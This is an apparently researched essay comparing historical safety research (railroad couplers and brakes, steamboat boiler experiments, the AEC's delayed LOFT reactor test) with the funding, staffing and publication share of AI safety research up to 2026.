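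Between 1889 and 1901, American trainmen's death rate from the risks that couplers and air brakes were meant to reduce fell by about 2.2 per 1,000. Their death rate from other causes rose by 1.0 per 1,000, which offset almost half of the improvement. British trainmen's total death rate fell by nearly half over the same period, from 4.26 to 2.21 per 1,000, while the American rate fell by only 14%.

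### Safer trains or harder-working trains

A railroad can use better brakes to stop sooner or to run faster. Suppose new brakes double the rate at which a train slows down. A train travelling at 20 miles an hour then stops in half the distance. But stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so the company could instead run the train at 28 miles an hour and stop in the same distance as before. A collision at full speed would then involve twice the energy. Developers face a similar choice with AI alignment methods that also speed up products.

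Some railroads did use the equipment to get more from their trains. Aldrich writes that it raised productivity as well as safety, and Linda Hall Library says improved brakes made longer and heavier trains possible. The engineering society ASME says Westinghouse's brake led to longer and faster locomotives. The rise in other deaths is what one would expect if companies used part of the safety gain to run heavier traffic.

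But the death rates do not prove that this happened. Railroads employed a third more trainmen in 1901 than in 1895, and new workers are more likely to get hurt. Each trainman may also have been moving more freight, so deaths per ton carried could have fallen while deaths per worker rose. Trains grew heavier partly because of better brakes, but also because of steel rails and stronger locomotives. There is strong evidence that the equipment reduced the accidents it was designed to prevent, but much weaker evidence that it caused other accidents.

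A 1908 federal law gave railroads a reason to reduce every kind of accident. It restricted the defences they could use when injured workers sued, and the cost of a death rose from about $200 to about $2,000. Large employers set up safety departments and began looking for hidden dangers. Railroad workers' death rates fell steadily after 1910.

### From patent to use

The danger of coupling cars attracted inventors almost from the start, but organised research only much later. Janney had a workable coupler in 1873, and railroads organised systematic tests in 1885. Most freight cars did not have safety couplers until around 1900, and their adoption depended mainly on a law, as with power-plant scrubbers. The link-and-pin did not stop railroads from growing: they added nearly 300,000 freight cars between 1889 and 1894, when most freight cars still lacked automatic couplers.

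A count of patents would therefore have been a badly misleading measure of brakemen's safety in 1887. The most valuable research was the testing that allowed railroads to agree on a standard, and they could have paid for it a decade earlier.

An earlier law would have helped more with couplers than with brakes. Congress could have asked the industry to choose a coupler in the late 1870s, when the Pennsylvania Railroad was already using Janney's on its passenger cars. If Congress had required air brakes on long freight trains then, railroads would have had to install brakes that threw the rear cars against the front ones.

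## Government safety research: steamboat boilers and nuclear reactors

No single railroad had much reason to pay for coupler tests that would help all of them, but a government can fund such research. In 1830 the US Treasury funded experiments on exploding steamboat boilers, and from the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded research on nuclear reactor accidents. The Treasury did not build or sell steamboats, whereas the AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and its most important safety test took place about ten years late.

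### Paying to find out why boilers exploded

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Over the next three decades 185 boats blew up on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

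The steamboat business kept growing despite the explosions. Passengers on the western rivers travelled about 31 million miles in 1825 and 1.9 billion in 1860. Many of the dead were paying passengers, who could not judge a boiler's safety by looking at it. The engineers who ran the boilers often knew little about steam, and some had apprenticed for only three months.

In 1827 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody claimed it. Engineers disagreed about what caused the explosions, so inventors could not be sure what to fix. There was also little money in settling the question, because an inventor could patent a valve but could not sell a proof that a popular theory was wrong.

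In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, to report on ways to prevent such accidents. He sent out two investigators, but boat owners and officers refused to help them. The Franklin Institute had meanwhile formed a committee on explosions, but planned only to send out questionnaires because it had just spent its donors' money on waterpower experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, one of its scientists, estimated the cost at about $1,500, and Ingham agreed. *Invention & Technology* calls this the first time the federal government advanced money for private research.

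### Three wrong theories

The committee built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and fitted both with thermometers and a water-level gauge. It used them to test what engineers believed about explosions.

The experiments showed that water in a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to some engineers' theory that boilers burst when this hydrogen exploded. In the tests, adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further, although other engineers thought the water would flash into steam so quickly that the boiler would burst. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, the experimenters made a boiler explode by feeding steam into it gradually, although western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

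They also tested a safety device that French law required, an alloy that was supposed to melt and give warning when a boiler got too hot. Steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made it less reliable. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube that let in the heat but kept out the pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

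The research also showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. This helped explain why most explosions happened at or near docks. The boilers' feed pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept boiling the water away. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal. Boatmen had noticed that low water was dangerous but didn't know why. The "doctor pump", which kept working at the dock, eventually remedied this and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

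### A weak law and a stronger one

The Franklin Institute published its report on explosions in 1836 and another on materials in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes the slow pace of regulation to opposition from boat owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about Congress's power to interfere with private property.

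The 1838 law required an inspection every six months but did not tell inspectors what to check. Inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that owners paid them for each inspection, so strict inspectors risked losing business. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

In 1852 Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service, with inspectors paid by the government. Each year they had to test every boiler on a passenger boat by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or cracks in this test instead of exploding. The law also required licences for engineers and pilots, a reliable water supply for the boilers, and a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

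### Research, regulation and ordinary improvement

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year, which let them calculate the risk per mile. The table averages their yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 54 |
| 1831–35 | 17 |
| 1836–40 | 18 |
| 1841–45 | 11 |
| 1846–52 | 8 |
| 1853–60 | 2 |

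Boilers were already getting safer before any federal law. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions fell from 16 that year to 5 in 1853. The actual rate for 1853–60 averaged about 63% below a projection of the earlier trend. The gap was much wider in 1853 than in 1860, so the law may have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

The timing supports the view that the law caused much of the drop, since tests for a similar break in 1848 and 1850 found none. But doctor pumps, better water gauges and stronger boiler ends also spread shortly before 1852, and the statistics cannot fully separate their effects from the law's.

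Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their evidence is much weaker here, because their statistical model contains no measure of research. The largest fall in the explosion rate came before the institute reported in 1836. Apart from the version in the institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report were available, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, which probably reached more engineers, but that was only three years before the new law. Much of the early improvement probably came from the many small changes mechanics and boilermakers made on their own.

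Some of the law's most useful requirements had also been proposed before the experiments. In 1817 a Philadelphia panel recommended locked safety valves and pressure tests for boilers, but the state legislature ignored it. The experiments helped by discrediting bad explanations, but politics contributed more than ignorance to the 35-year delay between the panel and the 1852 law.

### How a reactor can melt after it shuts down

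Congress gave the AEC its two conflicting duties in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The main account of how it handled them is *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Most American power reactors were and still are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel.

Control rods can quickly stop the chain reaction in such a reactor, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat can be about 7% of the reactor's previous output. In a plant that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 210 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it.

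In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The fuel can overheat within seconds. Its zirconium casing then reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the casing shatters, the fuel can collapse into a mass that water can't flow through. The emergency core cooling system is supposed to prevent this by quickly flooding or spraying the fuel with water.

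Until the mid-1960s, engineers expected the containment building, a steel and concrete shell around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. Companies then began ordering much larger reactors without enlarging the buildings in proportion. In 1966 members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who reviewed safety for the AEC, warned that molten fuel might burn through the floor or burst the building. A task force agreed in 1967 that containment could fail. Protecting the public now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real reactor accident.

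### A test ten years late

The AEC had been planning such a test since 1963. The Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, was to be a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident. At first they intended to let the fuel melt and study the results. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown.

The expected date of the main nuclear experiments kept moving back. The dates before 1978 come from Walker, and the last one from *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety.

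| Date of the estimate | Expected start of the main nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | By winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| September 1967 | May 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual start | December 1978 |

Walker gives several reasons for the delays up to 1971. The AEC's contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly and recruited too few good engineers. The change of purpose was sensible, but the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, insisted that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips objected that standards meant for commercial plants made little sense for a reactor built to undergo an accident. Tight budgets made the other problems worse, but Walker doubts they were the main cause.

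### Money for the breeder

Milton Shaw's priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Light-water reactors depend on a type of uranium that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, but a breeder turns the common type into plutonium, which can also fuel reactors. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them thought breeders could supply almost unlimited energy, and they wanted one quickly.

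Breeders needed safety research too, and it came out of the same budget. Walker reports these figures.

| Research | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All reactor safety | Fiscal 1963 | About $24 million |
| All reactor safety | Fiscal 1966 | $35.4 million (estimate) |
| LOFT | Fiscal 1964 | $1.2 million |
| LOFT | Fiscal 1966 | $5.2 million (estimate) |
| Light-water reactors | Mid-1960s | Over $30 million a year |
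| Light-water reactors | 1968–71 | About $23 million a year |
| Breeder safety | Fiscal 1969 | $5.2 million |
| Breeder safety | Fiscal 1970 | $7 million |

Light-water research thus lost at least $7 million a year, about as much as breeder safety received in 1970. It still had about three times the funding of breeder safety, but the cut came while utilities were ordering many large light-water reactors. The AEC suspended or ended several projects, and its Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

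Rofer (2015), who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory when its reactor division closed, gives a harsher account in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, writing that Milton Shaw shut down research on loss-of-coolant accidents. That goes too far, because LOFT's budget continued to rise slowly. Rofer also suggests that the lost research might have prevented the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which is possible but speculative. Researchers had designed LOFT mainly to study large pipe breaks, whereas at Three Mile Island confusing instruments led operators to mishandle a smaller loss of water.

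### The case for spending less

AEC officials had reasons for putting light-water safety second. Early reactors had run for years without a serious accident, and each new plant had several layers of protection. Officials believed that careful review of each design would keep the risk very low. They saw LOFT as a way to confirm and measure the safety margin, so finishing it did not seem urgent.

Money was also short. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were straining the federal budget, and in 1967 the Johnson administration told agencies to cut spending by 10%. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should grow when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that most of these plants had only construction permits, and that it had to settle many safety questions before they could operate. The bureau refused the large increases the AEC wanted for safety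 research but did not insist on cuts.

Officials expected industry to pay more of the cost as the light-water reactor matured. In May 1971 the reactor development division was still planning for federal spending to fall and industry spending to rise, according to the minutes of an advisory committee meeting, ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971). Manufacturers already paid for work on their own safety systems, but they thought their designs were safe and that the AEC should pay to answer questions it had raised. They offered to contribute to a joint programme only if the utilities did too.

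Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser on the AEC's regulatory staff, questioned this plan at the meeting because he did not see how the AEC could tell companies that research was necessary if they could get a licence without it. But making the research a condition of a licence would delay the plants the AEC was trying to promote. Hanauer suggested that withholding licences was one way to make manufacturers respond.

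### Promoter and judge

The AEC's two roles also affected what it told the public. In 1966 the advisory committee drafted a letter calling for a vigorous research programme on melting fuel and emergency cooling. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared the letter would harm the industry, and some of the public already opposed a new reactor at Indian Point, near New York City. He asked the committee to hold the letter back until a task force had studied the problem, and the committee agreed.

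Six of the task force's twelve members came from industry, and most or all of the rest worked for institutions that the AEC funded. Its chairman, William Ergen, warned that the report might be too optimistic. The task force still admitted in the report that containment could fail, but the AEC left the findings out of its press release. The AEC also removed the report's usual catalogue number, which made copies harder to obtain.

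The people who judged reactors at the AEC did not control the research they needed. ACRS minutes record a complaint that the development division described its research as a service to the regulators but reserved the right to choose which of their requests to pursue. The same division was building the breeder reactor. AI companies also make safety and product staff compete for resources, and OpenAI disbanded one of its safety teams in 2024.

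The Treasury had no programme that Bache's results could delay. It paid outsiders to test several theories and did not need any of them to be true. It lost this independence when it chose a boiler safety device of its own, because it then had a decision to defend. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes this controversial device, which the Treasury introduced after 1852.

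Independence would not have solved all the AEC's problems either. A separate agency could have hired a poor contractor or lost an argument with the Bureau of the Budget. The conflict of interest better explains the breeder's priority and the AEC's reluctance to publish bad news than it explains LOFT's construction problems.

### The water that never reached the core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

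The model was a crude copy of a real reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four. With more loops, some water might have reached the core by another route, so the result did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But nobody had predicted the result, which made it harder to trust the computer models that engineers used to predict cooling.

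Manufacturers claimed that the zirconium casing would not fail below 2,700°F, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it could become significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that the casing could swell more than industry tests had indicated, which might block the flow of water.

Hanauer led a task force to investigate. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" after learning that the Idaho researchers had taken their test model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT there were about to lose their jobs.

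The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, but the Washington Post reported them on its front page in May 1971. Seaborg then asked the budget office for money to do safety research "on a crash basis", and got a promise of $2 million. Another AEC official told Congress that the agency needed an extra $30 million or $40 million.

In June the AEC issued temporary rules before Hanauer's task force had finished its work. The rules required that the fuel casing get no hotter than 2,300°F in a loss-of-coolant accident, and companies had to assume that emergency water would be lost until the pressure fell. A few plants would have to cut their peak power by about 2% to 8%. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, and a congressional hearing on licensing was about to begin.

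### Dissent, hearings and a separate regulator

The dispute continued despite the rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed in 1969, argued that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. Some experts inside the system had narrower doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's concern that casing could become brittle even below the new temperature limit. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. A regulatory official named Rosen told the advisory committee that the programs could not predict the effects of a large break in one of the pipes that return water to the reactor. He still thought it an acceptable risk to keep existing reactors running until LOFT produced results.

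In December 1971 the licensing board for the new Indian Point reactor announced that it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence. Uncertainty about emergency cooling had started to hold up the industry's growth.

The AEC opened hearings on its cooling rules in early 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made modest changes and lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. During the hearings, *Science* published allegations that the development division had taken money from light-water safety research to speed up the breeder reactor, and had forbidden safety researchers to speak directly to the regulators. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, put light-water safety research under a different director and pushed for much more money.

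Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave reactor development to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also got its own research office. The regulators could now pay for studies without asking the people developing reactors. Governments that set up institutes to test AI have to decide whether to separate testing from promotion in the same way.

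LOFT finally ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, and researchers completed 43 nuclear and non-nuclear tests by the end of 1982. According to *Seventies*, the results showed that the official method of calculating a large loss-of-coolant accident tended to overstate the danger. The officials who had believed that reactors had a good safety margin were probably right about this kind of accident. But they had approved many large plants before they had the evidence, and if they had been wrong, those plants would have been expensive to change.

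### Waste could wait

Uncertainty about emergency cooling eventually delayed licences, but the lack of a permanent site for nuclear waste held back reactor construction much less, because plants could store their used fuel on site. Smith (1978) sent the NRC's commissioners the *Report on Goals for Radioactive Waste Management*, written by a group of consultants and staff. The group found that waste disposal "did not receive high priority in years past" because government and industry were concentrating on generating power and supplying fuel.

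The group thought that earlier efforts had paid too little attention to public policy, and that the country could manage the waste without a breakthrough in physics or dramatic new technology. Its members added that they might have made the same decisions if they had been in the same positions.

Regulation had given the AEC little reason to hurry. The agency expected to build and run a permanent disposal site itself, and nobody had required it to license the site. The 1974 law made the NRC responsible for licensing. But the waste would remain dangerous long after the 40 or 50 years that planners expected other nuclear facilities to operate, so many of the people it might harm were not yet born and could not press anyone to deal with it.

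## Who has paid for AI safety research, and how much

The Atomic Energy Commission paid for breeder and light-water safety research out of one budget, so historians can see when one gained at the other's expense. AI safety research has no single budget. Foundations, governments and companies have all paid for it, they define it differently, and companies publish very little about what they spend. Still, records show that one foundation supplied much of the donated money until about 2023 and that donations have grown very quickly since 2024.

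### Adding up the grants

One count of grants and public programmes from 2005 to mid-2026 has 79 entries totalling about $764 million. Philanthropists supplied $415 million of this, governments $339 million and companies $9 million. The largest funder in the count, at $177 million, is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The British government's AI safety institute is second, at $159 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, is third, at $144 million.

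Most of the government entries are announced budgets, not money that researchers have received, and some cover four or five years. The count leaves out about $268 million of venture investment in safety companies because those investors expect a profit.

The count also misses a lot of philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and other help for people entering the field). Those two years total nearly three times what the count records for the foundation over the whole period. Using the foundation's annual totals up to 2023 and its own figures for 2024 and 2025 raises the overall sum to roughly $1.4 billion by the end of 2025. With this correction, philanthropy stays well ahead of governments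 after 2023, whereas the itemised entries alone suggest that governments overtook it.

Manifund, a website where people publicly seek and give project funding, runs a larger database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* put its total at $2.8 billion, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put it at $3.5 billion by 1 November 2026. The increase partly reflects the large grants of 2026, but Manifund also guesses how much funders gave when they don't report it, and relies mostly on AI to label each grant's purpose.

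Estimates of AI safety funding differ as much because of definitions as because of missing grants. For Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024, one search of its grants database found about $28 million for technical safety, while the foundation itself has said "about $50 million". *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted $63.6 million for AI safety. The foundation later gave a figure of $168 million, which includes security and fieldbuilding. The highest figure is six times the lowest, but all four may be accurate for what they cover. The overview's 2024 total for all funders, $111.2 million, is less than the $168 million the foundation now reports for its own giving.

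### Budgets for 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures for the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
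| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, so philanthropic giving may have more than tripled in a year. Both totals are approximate, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The first figure for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.

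Spending on AI safety research is least certain for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

Coefficient Giving's billion is better documented. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier proposed debate as an oversight method. It also approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These figures are commitments, and Redwood will spend its grant over two years and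 Epoch over three, so spending on research will rise more slowly than the table suggests.

### What companies spend

These totals include almost none of what AI developers spend on their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by their average salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other expenses. For OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm called Conjecture, this came to $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). The estimate is now old, and it was probably low even when it was made, because the doubling was based on the tax returns of nonprofits that use far less computing power than these companies.

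Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the search had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. They also noted that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Safety could therefore make up a large share of what a company publishes even if the company spends little on it.

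This secrecy also makes it hard to compare safety spending with spending on AI as a whole. By January 2025 investors had put more than $11 billion into OpenAI and more than $7 billion into Anthropic. The $111 million in the overview's 2024 total is about 0.6% of the combined amount. But that investment covers several years and pays for chips, salaries, sales and the two companies' own safety teams. Dividing safety grants by investment in data centers has a similar problem, because most of that investment goes to buildings and equipment rather than research.

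A better comparison is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had about $1 billion a year for all computer science research when the overview appeared. Coefficient Giving expects to commit roughly the same amount to AI safety in 2026, so the field is no longer small by the standards of academic computer science. Comparing it with capability research would require budgets that companies keep private.

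### Safety's share of published research

Publication counts give a rough measure of safety's share of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find AI safety articles in a large collection of academic work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

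ETO deliberately defined AI safety broadly. Its *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists the car-parts maker Bosch among the ten companies with the most articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the research it counts is probably ordinary work on reliability. Growth was much faster in China (365%) than in the United States (66%), so American donors can't have been the main cause.

A narrower measure comes from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

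| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences also accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. The 2019 figures are too small for these multiples to mean much, but the change since 2023 is large. ETO's 2% figure therefore described 2023 fairly but is probably out of date, at least for the most selective part of the field.

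Safety organisations and their donors explain only part of this growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list researchers checked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did. The 2026 figure is a minimum, since the check covered only authors' affiliations and part of the acknowledgments. Even so, most of the new authors seem to have had other employers and funding.

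Of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about training methods for alignment. Only nine are about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Safety's overall share of papers can therefore rise while hardly anyone at these conferences works on a particular safety problem.

### How many people work on it

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Another 100 worked on policy, advocacy and related matters in 2022 and about 500 in 2025. These estimates come from lists of organisations, with staff numbers guessed partly from their websites.

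The lists contain obvious errors. The technical one includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It lists 10 staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member counted about 18. The other list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its staff thought only about a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. The lists omit most university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. The doubling of technical staff in three years is more believable than the exact numbers.

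*AI safety ecosystem research notes* describes a newer survey, funded by the training programme MATS, which covers the field just before "the incoming flood of 2026 funding". Headcounts made before that money arrived are a poor guide to how many jobs it will fund.

### What the money followed

People recognised the problem years before they could get much money to work on it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, but the count of grants includes almost none from before 2014. In January 2015 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field that year with about $1.2 million.

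Its giving rose to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 increase came from a single $30 million grant for the general support of OpenAI. Without that grant, giving would have doubled instead of increasing more than sixfold. OpenAI was also developing more capable AI, so it is unclear how much of the grant paid for safety research.

Annual giving to AI safety by Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts it at about $46 million in 2023, the first full year after the release. ChatGPT's release thus did not produce an immediate rise in Open Philanthropy's giving.

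Governments responded quickly. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and most of the other public programmes date from then or later. Companies followed with smaller sums. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, and in December OpenAI offered another $10 million in research grants. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in its latest round and now appears to be winding down.

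In an article, Coefficient Giving gave its reasons for the much larger increase in 2026. It says many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. It cites rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software, and the unprecedented growth in AI companies' revenue. It also expects other donors to arrive and wants research organisations to be ready for them. The article was partly an appeal for applicants, but the foundation's spending matches its explanation.

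This resembles Hughes's pattern in that people are paying to close a gap because they see it widening. But Edison's investors paid for research on copper because its cost was holding back sales, while Coefficient Giving is worried partly because AI companies' sales are growing so fast. A donor with this worry will give more when a danger doesn't slow the technology, whereas a system builder would have less reason to increase funding.

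### The FTX collapse and the next source of money

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly funding from one donor can start and stop. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the fund in February 2022, and by August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, compared with about $18 million from SFF in all of 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the grants made in the previous three months.

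Redwood Research received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX. Grants often last more than a year, so Redwood's spending may not have fallen as sharply, but such changes would have made it hard for a laboratory to plan. SFF increased its giving in 2023, which replaced some of the lost money. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calculated that funding for long-term and existential risks, a category wider than AI safety, was still 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022.

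AI safety research has more funders now, but they are less independent than they appear because some share donors or fund others. Moskovitz and Tuna are Coefficient Giving's main donors, and Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Tallinn both support Lightcone Commons. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes small grants. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the NSF's $20 million safety programme.

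Funding sources have diversified somewhat. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation more than doubled, to over $200 million, though that figure covers every cause it supports.

Much of the next funding for AI safety research will come from people who own shares in AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) ties this funding to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Only part of the money those organisations give will go to AI safety.

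Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Employees' donations and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink together, and he suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested heavily in AI too. One person he consulted replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would also be less useful if AI slowed down. That is plausible if investors leave because progress has stalled, but much less reassuring if share prices fall while the technology keeps improving, because researchers would then lose money when they needed it.

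Donors who made their money from AI may also be reluctant to support work that threatens it. Some funders have taken precautions against such conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, so it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### Papers without grants

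The records behind the $764 million total seem to show money and scientific interest going to different areas. Interpretability is the most extreme case, with only about $1 million in itemised grants but 657 papers found by a keyword search for 2025 alone. That is about 37 times the average number of papers per dollar. Governance and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves) had fewer papers per dollar than average.

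Most of the interpretability gap probably comes from what the records leave out. The 2025 headcount lists Anthropic under interpretability, with 40 technical safety staff. If only half of them worked on it, at an assumed salary of $200,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year under the overview's rule of doubling salaries. That is eight times the total of all itemised grants for interpretability since 2005. Universities pay many other authors. A general grant to a laboratory such as Redwood may also support several kinds of research without being recorded under any of them.

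The keyword counts also depend heavily on the search terms. An earlier search for interpretability used only that word and picked up almost all machine learning research; a narrower search cut the total severalfold. The factor of 37 is therefore not a sound basis for deciding where to donate. The counts do support the more modest claim that researchers can take up a topic in large numbers without safety grants if companies and universities employ them to work on it.

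### Is the field short of money or people?

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. No public figures show how far companies are from this target. If papers were a fair substitute for budgets, and other research stayed the same size, safety work would have to grow about 5.5-fold from its 8.3% share of conference papers to reach a third, or more than 24-fold from ETO's figure of 2%.

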